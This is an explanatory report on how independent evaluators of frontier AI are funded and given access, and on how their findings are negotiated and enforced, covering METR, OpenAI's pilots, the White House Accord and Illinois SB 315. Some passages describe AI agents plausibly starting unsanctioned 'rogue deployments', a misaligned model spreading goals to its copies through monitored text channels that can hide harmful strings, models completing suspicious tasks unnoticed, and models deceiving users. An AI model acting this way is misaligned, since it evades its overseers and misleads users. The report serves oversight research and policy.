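### How AI evaluators are paid

METR's standard policy is to take no payment from a developer for an independent assessment, but it accepts free API credits and used roughly $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face investigation. Wijk and colleagues could not spend the credits on salaries, and the credits probably cost OpenAI less than their list price. But the investigation depended on the credits, so OpenAI could have cut the analysis short by withholding them.

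SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm, asks some companies to cover its costs and does other assessments for free. It says in each public report whether it was paid, and never accepts funding that depends on the results.

Anthropic has chosen a more commercial arrangement, naming the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside organisation that works inside the company. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. If the evaluation went badly, Accenture could lose the evaluation contract and other revenue from the partnership. But it also has a wider business and reputation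 to protect, and could probably survive losing one client more easily than a small evaluator could. Neither point shows how Accenture will behave, but readers of its findings will need to know how much the partnership is worth to it.

Anthropic acknowledges that standards for evaluators' funding, access and reporting are not settled. It is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

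That money usually comes from donors, who may have their own interests. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many evaluators belong to a network financed by effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has heavily funded work on AI risks. He also objects to people moving back and forth between AI companies, evaluators and the charities that fund them. A donor with shares in an AI company might prefer reassuring findings, while one worried about human extinction might prefer alarming ones. Declining a developer's money therefore removes one conflict of interest but may leave others that are harder to see.

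### METR's two admissions

METR has twice acknowledged that its need for good relations with developers affected its work, although it took no payment from OpenAI for the second of these assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment.

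The second admission is in the August report on Hugging Face, where the investigators say that concern about discouraging future investigations affected some of their editorial judgements. METR says in both reports that it stands by its claims and conclusions.

Both statements could be true, since a report can leave out several embarrassing details and still reach the right conclusion. Leaving out weak or marginal claims is normal editing, and it biases a report only if flattering claims of the same quality stay in. Suppose an assessor has ten equally well-supported minor observations, five in a company's favour and five against it. If it drops three of the unfavourable ones to preserve the relationship, readers will see five points for the company and two against. METR does not say whether it applied the same test to flattering claims.

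The admissions deserve credit, because few readers could have discovered any of this. They also suggest that paying METR from another source would not solve the problem, because the developer would still control METR's access to the next model and the next incident. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as a "lopsided power dynamic". A company that loses METR can look for another evaluator or do without one, but METR has no other way to see that company's unreleased models.

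### AEF-1 and its gaps

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to set common rules in a standard called AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). METR used it for the May report. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, says it applies the standard by asking for versions of a model with and without safeguards, choosing its own methods, and controlling the analysis and the writing. A developer may identify confidential business information for removal but may not remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio tells readers whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

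AEF-1 requires that the company under evaluation "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest, and a checklist covers specific ones, such as whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or its direct competitors.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that an evaluator could truthfully answer "no" to that question a week after leaving the developer, or while negotiating to join it. He cites METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, during which he says one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job. He links to METR's own process disclosures, so METR seems to have volunteered this fact even though the checklist did not require it. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

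He also objects that the rule on control covers only the company under evaluation. A competitor could control the evaluator without breaking the rule, though the evaluator would have to disclose any stake the competitor held. Anthropic invested in the AI company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds shares, the risk is that Goodfire might be too harsh on OpenAI, whereas the usual worry is that an auditor will be too lenient with its client.

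Asking about the past four years and about job offers would easily close some of these gaps. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts arguably covers them already, but it lets the evaluator decide what is relevant. Bak-Coleman's other objection, that hopes of future access can influence a current evaluation, is harder to address through disclosure. Every evaluator that wants to return has this conflict, and listing it in every report would not help a reader tell which findings the conflict had changed.

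### The open letter on embedded evaluators

On 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with stricter demands. More than 100 people signed it, all in a personal capacity, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several signatories work for evaluators, which could gain business if companies adopted the letter's terms.

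The letter calls on all frontier AI companies to embed evaluators under at least five conditions:

- Evaluators must be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies must not own or govern them, have other significant commercial business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report disagreements with one another and with the company's staff.
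- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board, and any redaction process should have a time limit and protect only specified interests such as security and privacy.
- Companies must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding arrangements that give them confidence they will stay funded.
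- Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, with exceptions for sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

Accenture's partnership with Anthropic appears to conflict with the first of these conditions, unless their joint business is too small to count as significant. Direct payment by Anthropic does not, since the letter bans only payment that depends on the findings. The letter also lets companies choose their evaluators. Its protection against retaliation addresses evaluators' need to be invited back. But it does not specifically mention a company that lets a contract expire and then picks a more lenient evaluator, which the company could explain as wanting a fresh perspective.

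### Pooled funds and assigned auditors

Proposals for reducing a developer's influence differ in which kinds of dependence they address.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Dependence on being invited back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common practice | Developer | Developer, donors or the evaluator itself | Strong |
| Pooled fund | Developer, unless the fund also assigns auditors | Several developers or other funders together | Weaker for money, unchanged for access |
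| Public assignment | A regulator or other public body | Fees on developers, or taxpayers | Mostly moves to the public body |
| Random assignment | A lottery among qualified auditors | Any of the above | Weakest, if developers cannot refuse |

None of these arrangements stops an auditor from selling the developer other services. Preventing that requires a separate ban, or at least a rule that bars an auditor who does so from auditing that developer.

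Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, would provide the first money. Pooling the money makes it harder for one company to punish an evaluator for a finding. If five companies contribute equally, an evaluator that angers one of them loses at most a fifth of its funding. But the companies may all prefer lenient evaluations, and a fund run by their own association could reflect that preference.

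*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* suggests that no single funder should be indispensable to an evaluator, and that AI companies should hold no seats on the evaluator's board. These rules would protect the evaluator's budget, though a developer could still deny it access.

If a public body assigned auditors, it could match their expertise to the model, for example by sending a biosecurity specialist to audit a model that poses biological risks. The auditor would then have to please officials more than the developer, which is an improvement only if the officials want accurate findings. A government eager for its companies to win a technological race might not. A lottery prevents both companies and officials from choosing an auditor they favour, but it could assign an unqualified one unless each draw is limited to auditors with the right skills.

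The strongest objection to any assignment system is that few auditors have the necessary skills. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as relying on "a handful of small third-party groups". Suppose that six organisations can assess whether a model might sabotage its developer, but two have conflicts of interest and one has no free staff. A lottery would then choose among three. If the developer can veto one of them for security reasons, only two remain, and it can probably guess which kind of audit it will get. Striking off an auditor for poor work would also be difficult, because there might be no replacement.

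Frequent rotation would waste some of this scarce expertise, since an auditor needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where the cost of getting to know a client is high. A non-renewable term of, say, three years would let the auditor learn the company without worrying about reappointment. The auditor would still need protection from dismissal during the term, and would have to be willing to criticise a company it might later want to work for.

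Backchecks need fewer qualified organisations than a full lottery, because a second team repeats only a sample of the work. Developers and evaluators could begin them before any law requires assignment. After an audit, an independent funder could choose a fifth of the published tests and pay another evaluator to rerun them on a preserved copy of the model. With so few evaluators, the second might expect the first to check its work the following year, and both might be lenient. Duflo and colleagues raise a similar concern about Gujarat, where the engineers who repeated the readings might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

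## How developers and auditors negotiate the published text

The developer usually sees the findings before the public does and can try to change them, regardless of who selects and pays the auditor. How much it can change depends on the contract. Suppose a new auditor tests the earlier example's chatbot filter in several languages and sends the developer a draft report. According to the draft, the filter stopped 98 of 100 attacks in English but only 60 of 100 in Polish, engineers had known about the problem since January, and the weakness is serious.

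The developer can correct factual errors. If 20 of the Polish attacks ran against an outdated version of the filter, the auditor should leave them out. But readers then depend on the developer's records of which version was running, and on its willingness to point out errors that favour it as well as those that don't.

A developer commenting on tone might ask the auditor to write "a weakness" instead of "a serious weakness", which leaves the reported facts unchanged. Specialists who can interpret the numbers lose little from this change, but other readers rely on the adjective because they don't know whether 40 successful attacks in 100 is unusual.

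A developer could ask the auditor to delete a sentence showing that the company already knew about a problem in January, because the evidence comes from confidential internal emails. Unless the auditor marks the gap, readers won't know that anything is missing, and may assume that the audit uncovered the problem and give the developer credit for repairing it promptly.

Some contracts give the developer approval over the whole text, so it can block publication. This also gives the developer more influence over tone, since the auditor knows that one unwelcome adjective could lead it to reject the entire report. Readers of the published version can't tell which changes the auditor agreed with and which it accepted only to get approval.

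The developer may also be able to withdraw before there is anything to publish. If the audit is secret, readers never learn that it began, so, as in the earlier disclosure models, they have little reason to be suspicious when nothing is published.

### METR's review of a 16-person survey

The fullest public record of such a negotiation is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published on 8 May. In the section under review, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Claude Opus 4.6 scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show what it was unable to do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

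The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. Eleven people chose the most sceptical answer available, "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. Three thought replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible.

Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It wrote in the risk report that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence with METR, however, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that an accurate summary would say that fifteen participants put the chance below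 50% and one did not directly answer.

METR, an outside reviewer, had already repeated the mistake in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), where it wrote that all five people had changed their answers to negative ones after the follow-up. It could give the right count in May because Anthropic had by then told it about the missing answer.

The survey's design affected all sixteen answers, not just the one that was miscounted. Fifteen people who each put the chance at 1% would have produced the same result as fifteen who each put it at 45%. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

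METR also thought the survey's framing could have encouraged low answers. Staff could see from the title and opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4 for AI research, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stronger protections. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

Following up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk could bias the result too. If some participants had misread the question in each direction, Anthropic would have corrected only those whose answers made the model look too capable. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

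### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought that Anthropic's report did not establish this. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. METR based its agreement mainly on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's private evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, also helped, but METR did not consider it sufficient.

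METR had therefore reached one finding about the model and another about Anthropic's reasoning. A headline such as "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would convey only the finding about the model. The difference will matter more when a reviewer has to assess a model before release. Anthropic could run the same survey and get the same answers, but the reviewer would not have months of public use to make up for the survey's flaws.

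The severity ratings also depend on this outside evidence. METR calls a flaw "critical" if it makes METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion, and "significant" if it creates real uncertainty about a claim without changing that conclusion. It rated several flaws in the argument as significant and none as critical. METR wrote that without the outside evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have rated some flaws critical if the answers had been inadequate. A developer would therefore be claiming too much if it cited the absence of critical flaws as proof of good evidence.

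METR also thought that Anthropic's argument missed the danger from AI that only partly automates research. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, research could still speed up enormously. METR accepted that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but was unsure whether this was enough to consider the risk low.

### Two versions of each review

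The review took two months. Anthropic shared supporting documents on 6 March, and METR sent back a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April, METR sent Anthropic two finished versions. The original review covers the risk report as it stood that day, while the updated review covers the report as METR expected Anthropic to revise it.

METR dropped two objections from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to acknowledge the survey participant who never answered directly, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. Without that word, readers could think that staff had ruled out reaching the threshold even with large improvements, which the survey had not asked about.

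Dropping the objections changed one of the review's main ratings, on how Anthropic presented its evidence, from a significant issue to no issue. A footnote explained that the new rating assumed Anthropic would correct the survey result. A reader who missed the footnote would have credited Anthropic with a correction it had not yet published. METR still expected the correction when it released both versions on 8 May, and it advised readers to use the original.

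METR had worked the same way on the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, which Anthropic revised in March after seeing a draft review. METR then removed two significant issues from its review, along with six minor ones and one already resolved in private correspondence. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic's main argument against the model having dangerous goals dealt mostly with reinforcement learning (training by reward), although such goals could also arise at other stages of training.

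METR reached the same overall conclusion in both reviews, agreeing that the risk of Opus 4.6 substantially enabling a catastrophe through misaligned actions (those that conflict with its developer's intentions) was very low but not negligible. It would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Here too, METR (2026) recommended the review of the text it originally received.

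The paired reviews show which flaws the auditor found and the developer then tried to fix. If METR had published only its last version, readers would have seen a better argument from Anthropic and fewer objections, with no sign that the review had contributed to either. They would also have known less about how well Anthropic had assessed the risk on its own, which will help them judge the next report it publishes without outside review.

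Readers can also compare the two versions to check the auditor's account of its own changes. In the March version, METR lists the issues it removed and mentions that it reworded a few others, but readers have to compare the documents to find the rewording. For example, Anthropic had argued that a misaligned copy of the model could spread its goals to other copies only through plain-text channels, which Anthropic monitors. In the February version, METR (2026) objected that plain text can still be hard to interpret, because a string that looks harmless to people might cause a model to misbehave. This objection is missing from the March version and from its list of removed issues, though a related criticism of the monitoring remains.

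### Private answers and an unused veto

Anthropic answered some of METR's objections privately. METR had originally criticised Anthropic for not investigating why Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to help with AI safety research, but withdrew the criticism after Anthropic gave it some information about the cause. The published review notes that private correspondence resolved the issue but does not give the cause, so readers cannot judge whether the explanation was good.

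METR sometimes disclosed enough for readers to see why it had changed its mind. It downgraded one issue from significant to minor after Anthropic told it more about a scan of training environments for incentives to seek power. METR reported that the scan had failed in 4% of the environments and Anthropic had done a basic human review to check that these were no more worrying than the rest. In another case, Anthropic admitted methodological problems in a test of whether the model could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed, and said the reported score was probably too high. This made METR slightly less worried about the score but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

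A nondisclosure agreement covered both exercises. It gave Anthropic the right to redact METR's reviews and, while METR was still piloting the process, a general right to veto them. Anthropic never used the veto. In March, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about the changes in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In May, Anthropic made no redactions. METR says it wants future agreements to limit the developer to redactions.

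METR published its judgement that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, so Anthropic's veto did not prevent serious criticism. It could still have affected smaller choices, because an auditor that knows about a veto can soften a sentence before the developer sees it. There is no public evidence that METR did so. Anthropic also allowed METR to say throughout that a review was under way, so METR could have told readers to expect a report before any veto.

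METR read all five passages redacted from Anthropic's sabotage report. Anthropic had justified four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of those four passages contained no intellectual property, though Anthropic had accurately described it as commercially sensitive. METR also thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little harm, but it did not think any of the redactions had much influence on its conclusions.

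The section on automated research contained no redactions for METR to assess, but it relied heavily on the unpublished survey and on internal tests and monitoring. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence out of the report. A company can therefore avoid having its omissions reviewed by leaving sensitive material out of the draft from the start, and a report with no redactions may leave out more than one with five. In both reviews, METR listed the kinds of private evidence it saw. It could help address this problem by also assessing whether each kind should have been public.

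### The Frontier Risk Report

METR gave up less control over the text of its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, on AI agents used inside four companies. METR describes roughly the following procedure:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.
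2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could have details redacted or made anonymous.
4. METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve.
5. One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a courtesy draft. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

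A company could leave the project silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. It could therefore have read METR's private report about it, disliked the conclusions and withdrawn. Readers know that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth joined and left.

Such an exit could hide one company's results and also distort the overall finding. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission) but could not make them highly robust. If a company with unusually weak monitoring had dropped out, METR would have gotten a more reassuring picture of the industry from the remaining companies.

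The silent exit may therefore be worse for readers than the veto in Anthropic's agreements. If a company vetoes a review after the reviewer has publicly said it is under way, readers can tell that the review is missing, but they have no way to notice a silent exit. A rule against silent exits might have led to fewer participants, since METR could not make any company join. A compromise would be to publish the number of companies that began the exercise without naming any that left.

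METR stated that, apart from what the report pointed out, none of the companies had redacted anything that mattered to METR's conclusions. METR would have qualified this statement if it had considered a missing detail highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that this judgement was subjective, and that it removed several interesting details supporting its main claims without qualifying the statement.

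The statement is useful to readers who share METR's question and trust its judgement, but less useful to readers with a different question. A business choosing between two of the companies would want to know which had the weaker monitoring, but METR let companies anonymise details and tried not to invite comparisons. A company's name could decide the customer's choice even if it didn't affect METR's conclusion about the industry. Removing supporting evidence also affects readers who only want to check METR's reasoning, because a correct conclusion may then look weaker than it is.

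### The autumn 2026 negotiations

In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, according to one person, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

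The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices might take trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have company staff observe the evaluators at work. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Applying that rule to whole organisations would reduce an already small supply of evaluators and make each of them more dependent on one developer. The rule would give much of the same protection, with smaller drawbacks, if it applied only to individuals.

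Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. With new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other.

New evaluators may well make more factual mistakes and have less experience protecting secrets, but Anthropic could deal with both problems through comments and redactions, without approving the whole text. Its arrangement also gives a new firm a reason to avoid offending Anthropic, since the firm presumably hopes to join the trusted group. Anthropic could block reports by Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, if it treats Faculty as a new firm, though the terms for Faculty were still unsettled in September.

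OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions. How much this differs from approval depends on what counts as confidential. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published earlier, the term covers the evaluator's own work product. A company that can redact the results as confidential has little need for a separate right of approval. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

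### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations, including the Apollo Research pilot described earlier. METR will look for misbehaviour in a large training run. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

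The table compares their terms with those that Anthropic described to Reuters. A dash marks a point that Reuters does not report.

| Arrangement | Access | Approval of the text | Grounds for redaction | Right to object | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Apollo | Code, training data, records and intermediate versions of models, within agreed models, periods and questions; approved staff | Apollo publishes its own conclusions after redaction | Confidential information, including supporting evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Can explain how redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions | Four months |
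| OpenAI and METR | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | METR publishes after redaction | Confidential information | OpenAI's general procedure for disputes | First phase covers one training run |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models, at least one of them internal only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Transluce has editorial control, but cannot publish results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Can appeal to executives and a board committee, and can report refused requests for access | Six weeks |
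| OpenAI and Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, mainly to study training runs | Goodfire publishes after redaction | Confidential information | OpenAI's general procedure for disputes | Findings appear as the work progresses |
| Anthropic | Still under discussion for its first embedded evaluator | None for evaluators it knows; Anthropic approves reports by new ones | Concerned about trade secrets | – | – |

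According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI can also limit the evidence that Apollo publishes to support its conclusions. Apollo could then publish an unfavourable conclusion that other researchers cannot check, and OpenAI could dispute it without releasing the evidence.

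The rule that unfavourable findings are not a reason for redaction is valuable but difficult to enforce. An embarrassing document may also contain a real trade secret, and OpenAI could justify removing the document by citing the secret alone. Apollo Research's best protection is its right to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo calls this kind of openness about the conditions of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot.

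The most important restriction in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* concerns internal-only models. Suppose a released model deceives its users in 2 of 100 tests and an internal model does so in 12 of 100. Transluce could publish only the released model's result. Its report would be accurate, but readers would not learn that OpenAI's staff were working with a model that deceived people six times as often.

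Someone outside OpenAI's management would still learn the missing result, because Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to this committee, either directly or after raising them with OpenAI's executives. The committee may be able to put pressure on the company, but it cannot share the result with customers or rival researchers unless it decides to publish.

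Transluce does not accept payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff who take part. They plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027. thezvi quotes OpenAI as expecting it to last about eight weeks and to cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to fix problems during training, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. The work may make the models safer without telling the public much about how safe they are.

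### The dispute over employee-level access

Critics compared these terms with a September promise by OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, to give evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, quoted by Boise State Public Radio, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back".

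Mikita Balesni, another of the three, wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. According to thezvi, he asked colleagues why these conversations were happening at all after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. The newsletter also criticizes the four pilots because none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Better access within the agreed topics would not add such a check.

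METR had set out a more demanding standard in October. Mother Jones quotes METR's proposal that independent experimenters should ideally be able to use about as much of the company's code and infrastructure as its own researchers on similar topics, including training code and simulation tools. METR also wanted a broad survey of how a developer's models misbehave. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR was "less expansive". METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen training run, but it cannot switch to a different run that it thinks deserves more attention. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed that METR will test OpenAI's monitoring systems, but they were still discussing the scope in November.

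OpenAI argues that access should depend on "what each evaluation needs", ITPro reports. The company says it gives assessors some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance in assessing key safety claims. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

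There is a reasonable case for an agreed scope. An evaluator that studies one training run does not need every product plan, and each extra document increases the damage a leak could do. A narrow question can also produce a clearer answer than six weeks of open-ended investigation at a large company. Ordinary employees don't see everything either, and METR's proposal asked only for the access an employee working on similar questions would have.

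OpenAI and its critics therefore disagree mainly about who decides what an evaluation needs. An employee who notices something odd can usually ask a colleague or search the company's messages before knowing whether it matters. Under these agreements, an assessor often has to ask OpenAI first and justify the request with what little the assessor already knows. OpenAI can refuse a request that would have uncovered a serious problem, either unknowingly or to prevent the discovery.

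Transluce's agreement will provide some evidence about how OpenAI uses this power. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and it has promised to report its requests, which ones OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If OpenAI approves nearly every reasonable request, its case for starting with a narrow scope will look stronger. A few refusals about the same system would be more worrying than a larger number spread across unrelated topics. Readers could distinguish these patterns only if Transluce is allowed to describe each request in enough detail.

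## When a finding obliges anyone to act

Suppose the auditor publishes its finding, in the wording it wanted, that the chatbot filter stopped only 60 of 100 attacks in Polish. The developer may have to repair the filter or delay a release, or it may not even have to reply. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published create no duty to act on a finding, so that duty would have to come from a public commitment or a law.

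### Company frameworks and the White House Accord

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they assess severe risks and what safeguards they will use. A framework can contain a stopping rule. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reached the "High" level of capability needed sufficient safeguards before release. But OpenAI decided whether a model had reached that level and whether the safeguards were sufficient. An internal group, which could draw on outside opinions, made a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate made the final decision. Under these rules, the Polish result could have delayed a release only if OpenAI's leaders agreed that it was serious enough.

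On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding, but that it is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee these three controls (*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026).

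Under the Accord, both the internal team and the board committee are supposed to ensure that problems are "remediated", so a company that accepted the Polish result as a problem and did nothing would be breaking its commitment. But the four commitments set no deadline, and they do not oblige a company to delay a release, publish the result or pay a penalty. The company also decides what counts as a problem. The external auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a filter that the developer intended only for English could pass the audit even if it failed in Polish.

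Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the Accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Two signatories could therefore both report a successful audit after very different tests. The signatories have agreed to meet to develop standards, and they wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For now, the president describes the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A consumer protection agency might treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but the Accord's promises are so vague that the agency would have trouble proving a company had broken one.

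### Illinois: a duty to be audited

Illinois had already set firmer requirements in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. Sources disagree on whether New York requires an audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reads the New York and California laws as requiring developers only to describe how they use third parties. The law firm quotes the statutory wording, which makes its reading more convincing.

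The 2025 version of another California bill, AB 1405, would have had AI auditors enroll with a state agency and let the public report misconduct by them. Such a register could help a developer's customers avoid bad auditors, but it would not make the developer act on an auditor's findings.

The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) begins on 1 January 2028 and covers developers that make the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The enrolled text, which the legislature sent to the governor, does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business like Accenture's with Anthropic would disqualify an auditor.

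The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's main requirements, which include publishing a safety framework and following it. The framework must cover ten topics, such as risk thresholds, cybersecurity and the company's own use of its models, but the Act sets no minimum level of safety. A developer that commits in its framework to testing the filter only in English can therefore pass the audit with a filter that fails in Polish. If the developer commits to testing every language the model supports but skips Polish, the auditor must report any material deviation, explain it and make any recommendations for improvement.

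The developer does not have to follow those recommendations or reply to them. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The pressure to act comes from a separate provision that penalises a developer for breaking its own framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. An adverse finding is therefore useful evidence for a lawsuit but does not start one automatically. Nothing in the Act requires the attorney general to follow the auditor's conclusions when deciding whether to sue.

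A developer can also comply more easily by removing the promise about languages from its framework, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. The next auditor would then measure it against the weaker framework. The Act does not forbid such a change, though having to publish it may discourage developers, since customers and journalists can compare the versions.

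The rules on access and honesty are stronger. The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, though the developer may ban copying or require the auditor to read them on site. The Act does not expressly guarantee interviews with staff or direct access to models. The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and because the ban is not limited to public statements, it appears to cover what a developer tells its auditor. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Withholding a record is harder to punish, because the Act's list of penalties does not include it. The attorney general would probably have to argue that an audit without the record was not the audit the Act requires.

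State officials might never learn that a record was missing. The attorney general and the Illinois emergency management agency receive the same redacted report as the public, and any access they request is also subject to redactions. The developer may redact only on specified grounds, such as trade secrets, security and public safety, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. But the Illinois General Assembly created no procedure for an official to read the full text and judge whether a redaction was justified.

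TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", WTOP News reports. This is a reasonable worry about the phrase "substantially complied". The objection would be much stronger if auditors also had to decide whether a developer's safeguards were good enough, as a bill in Congress would require.

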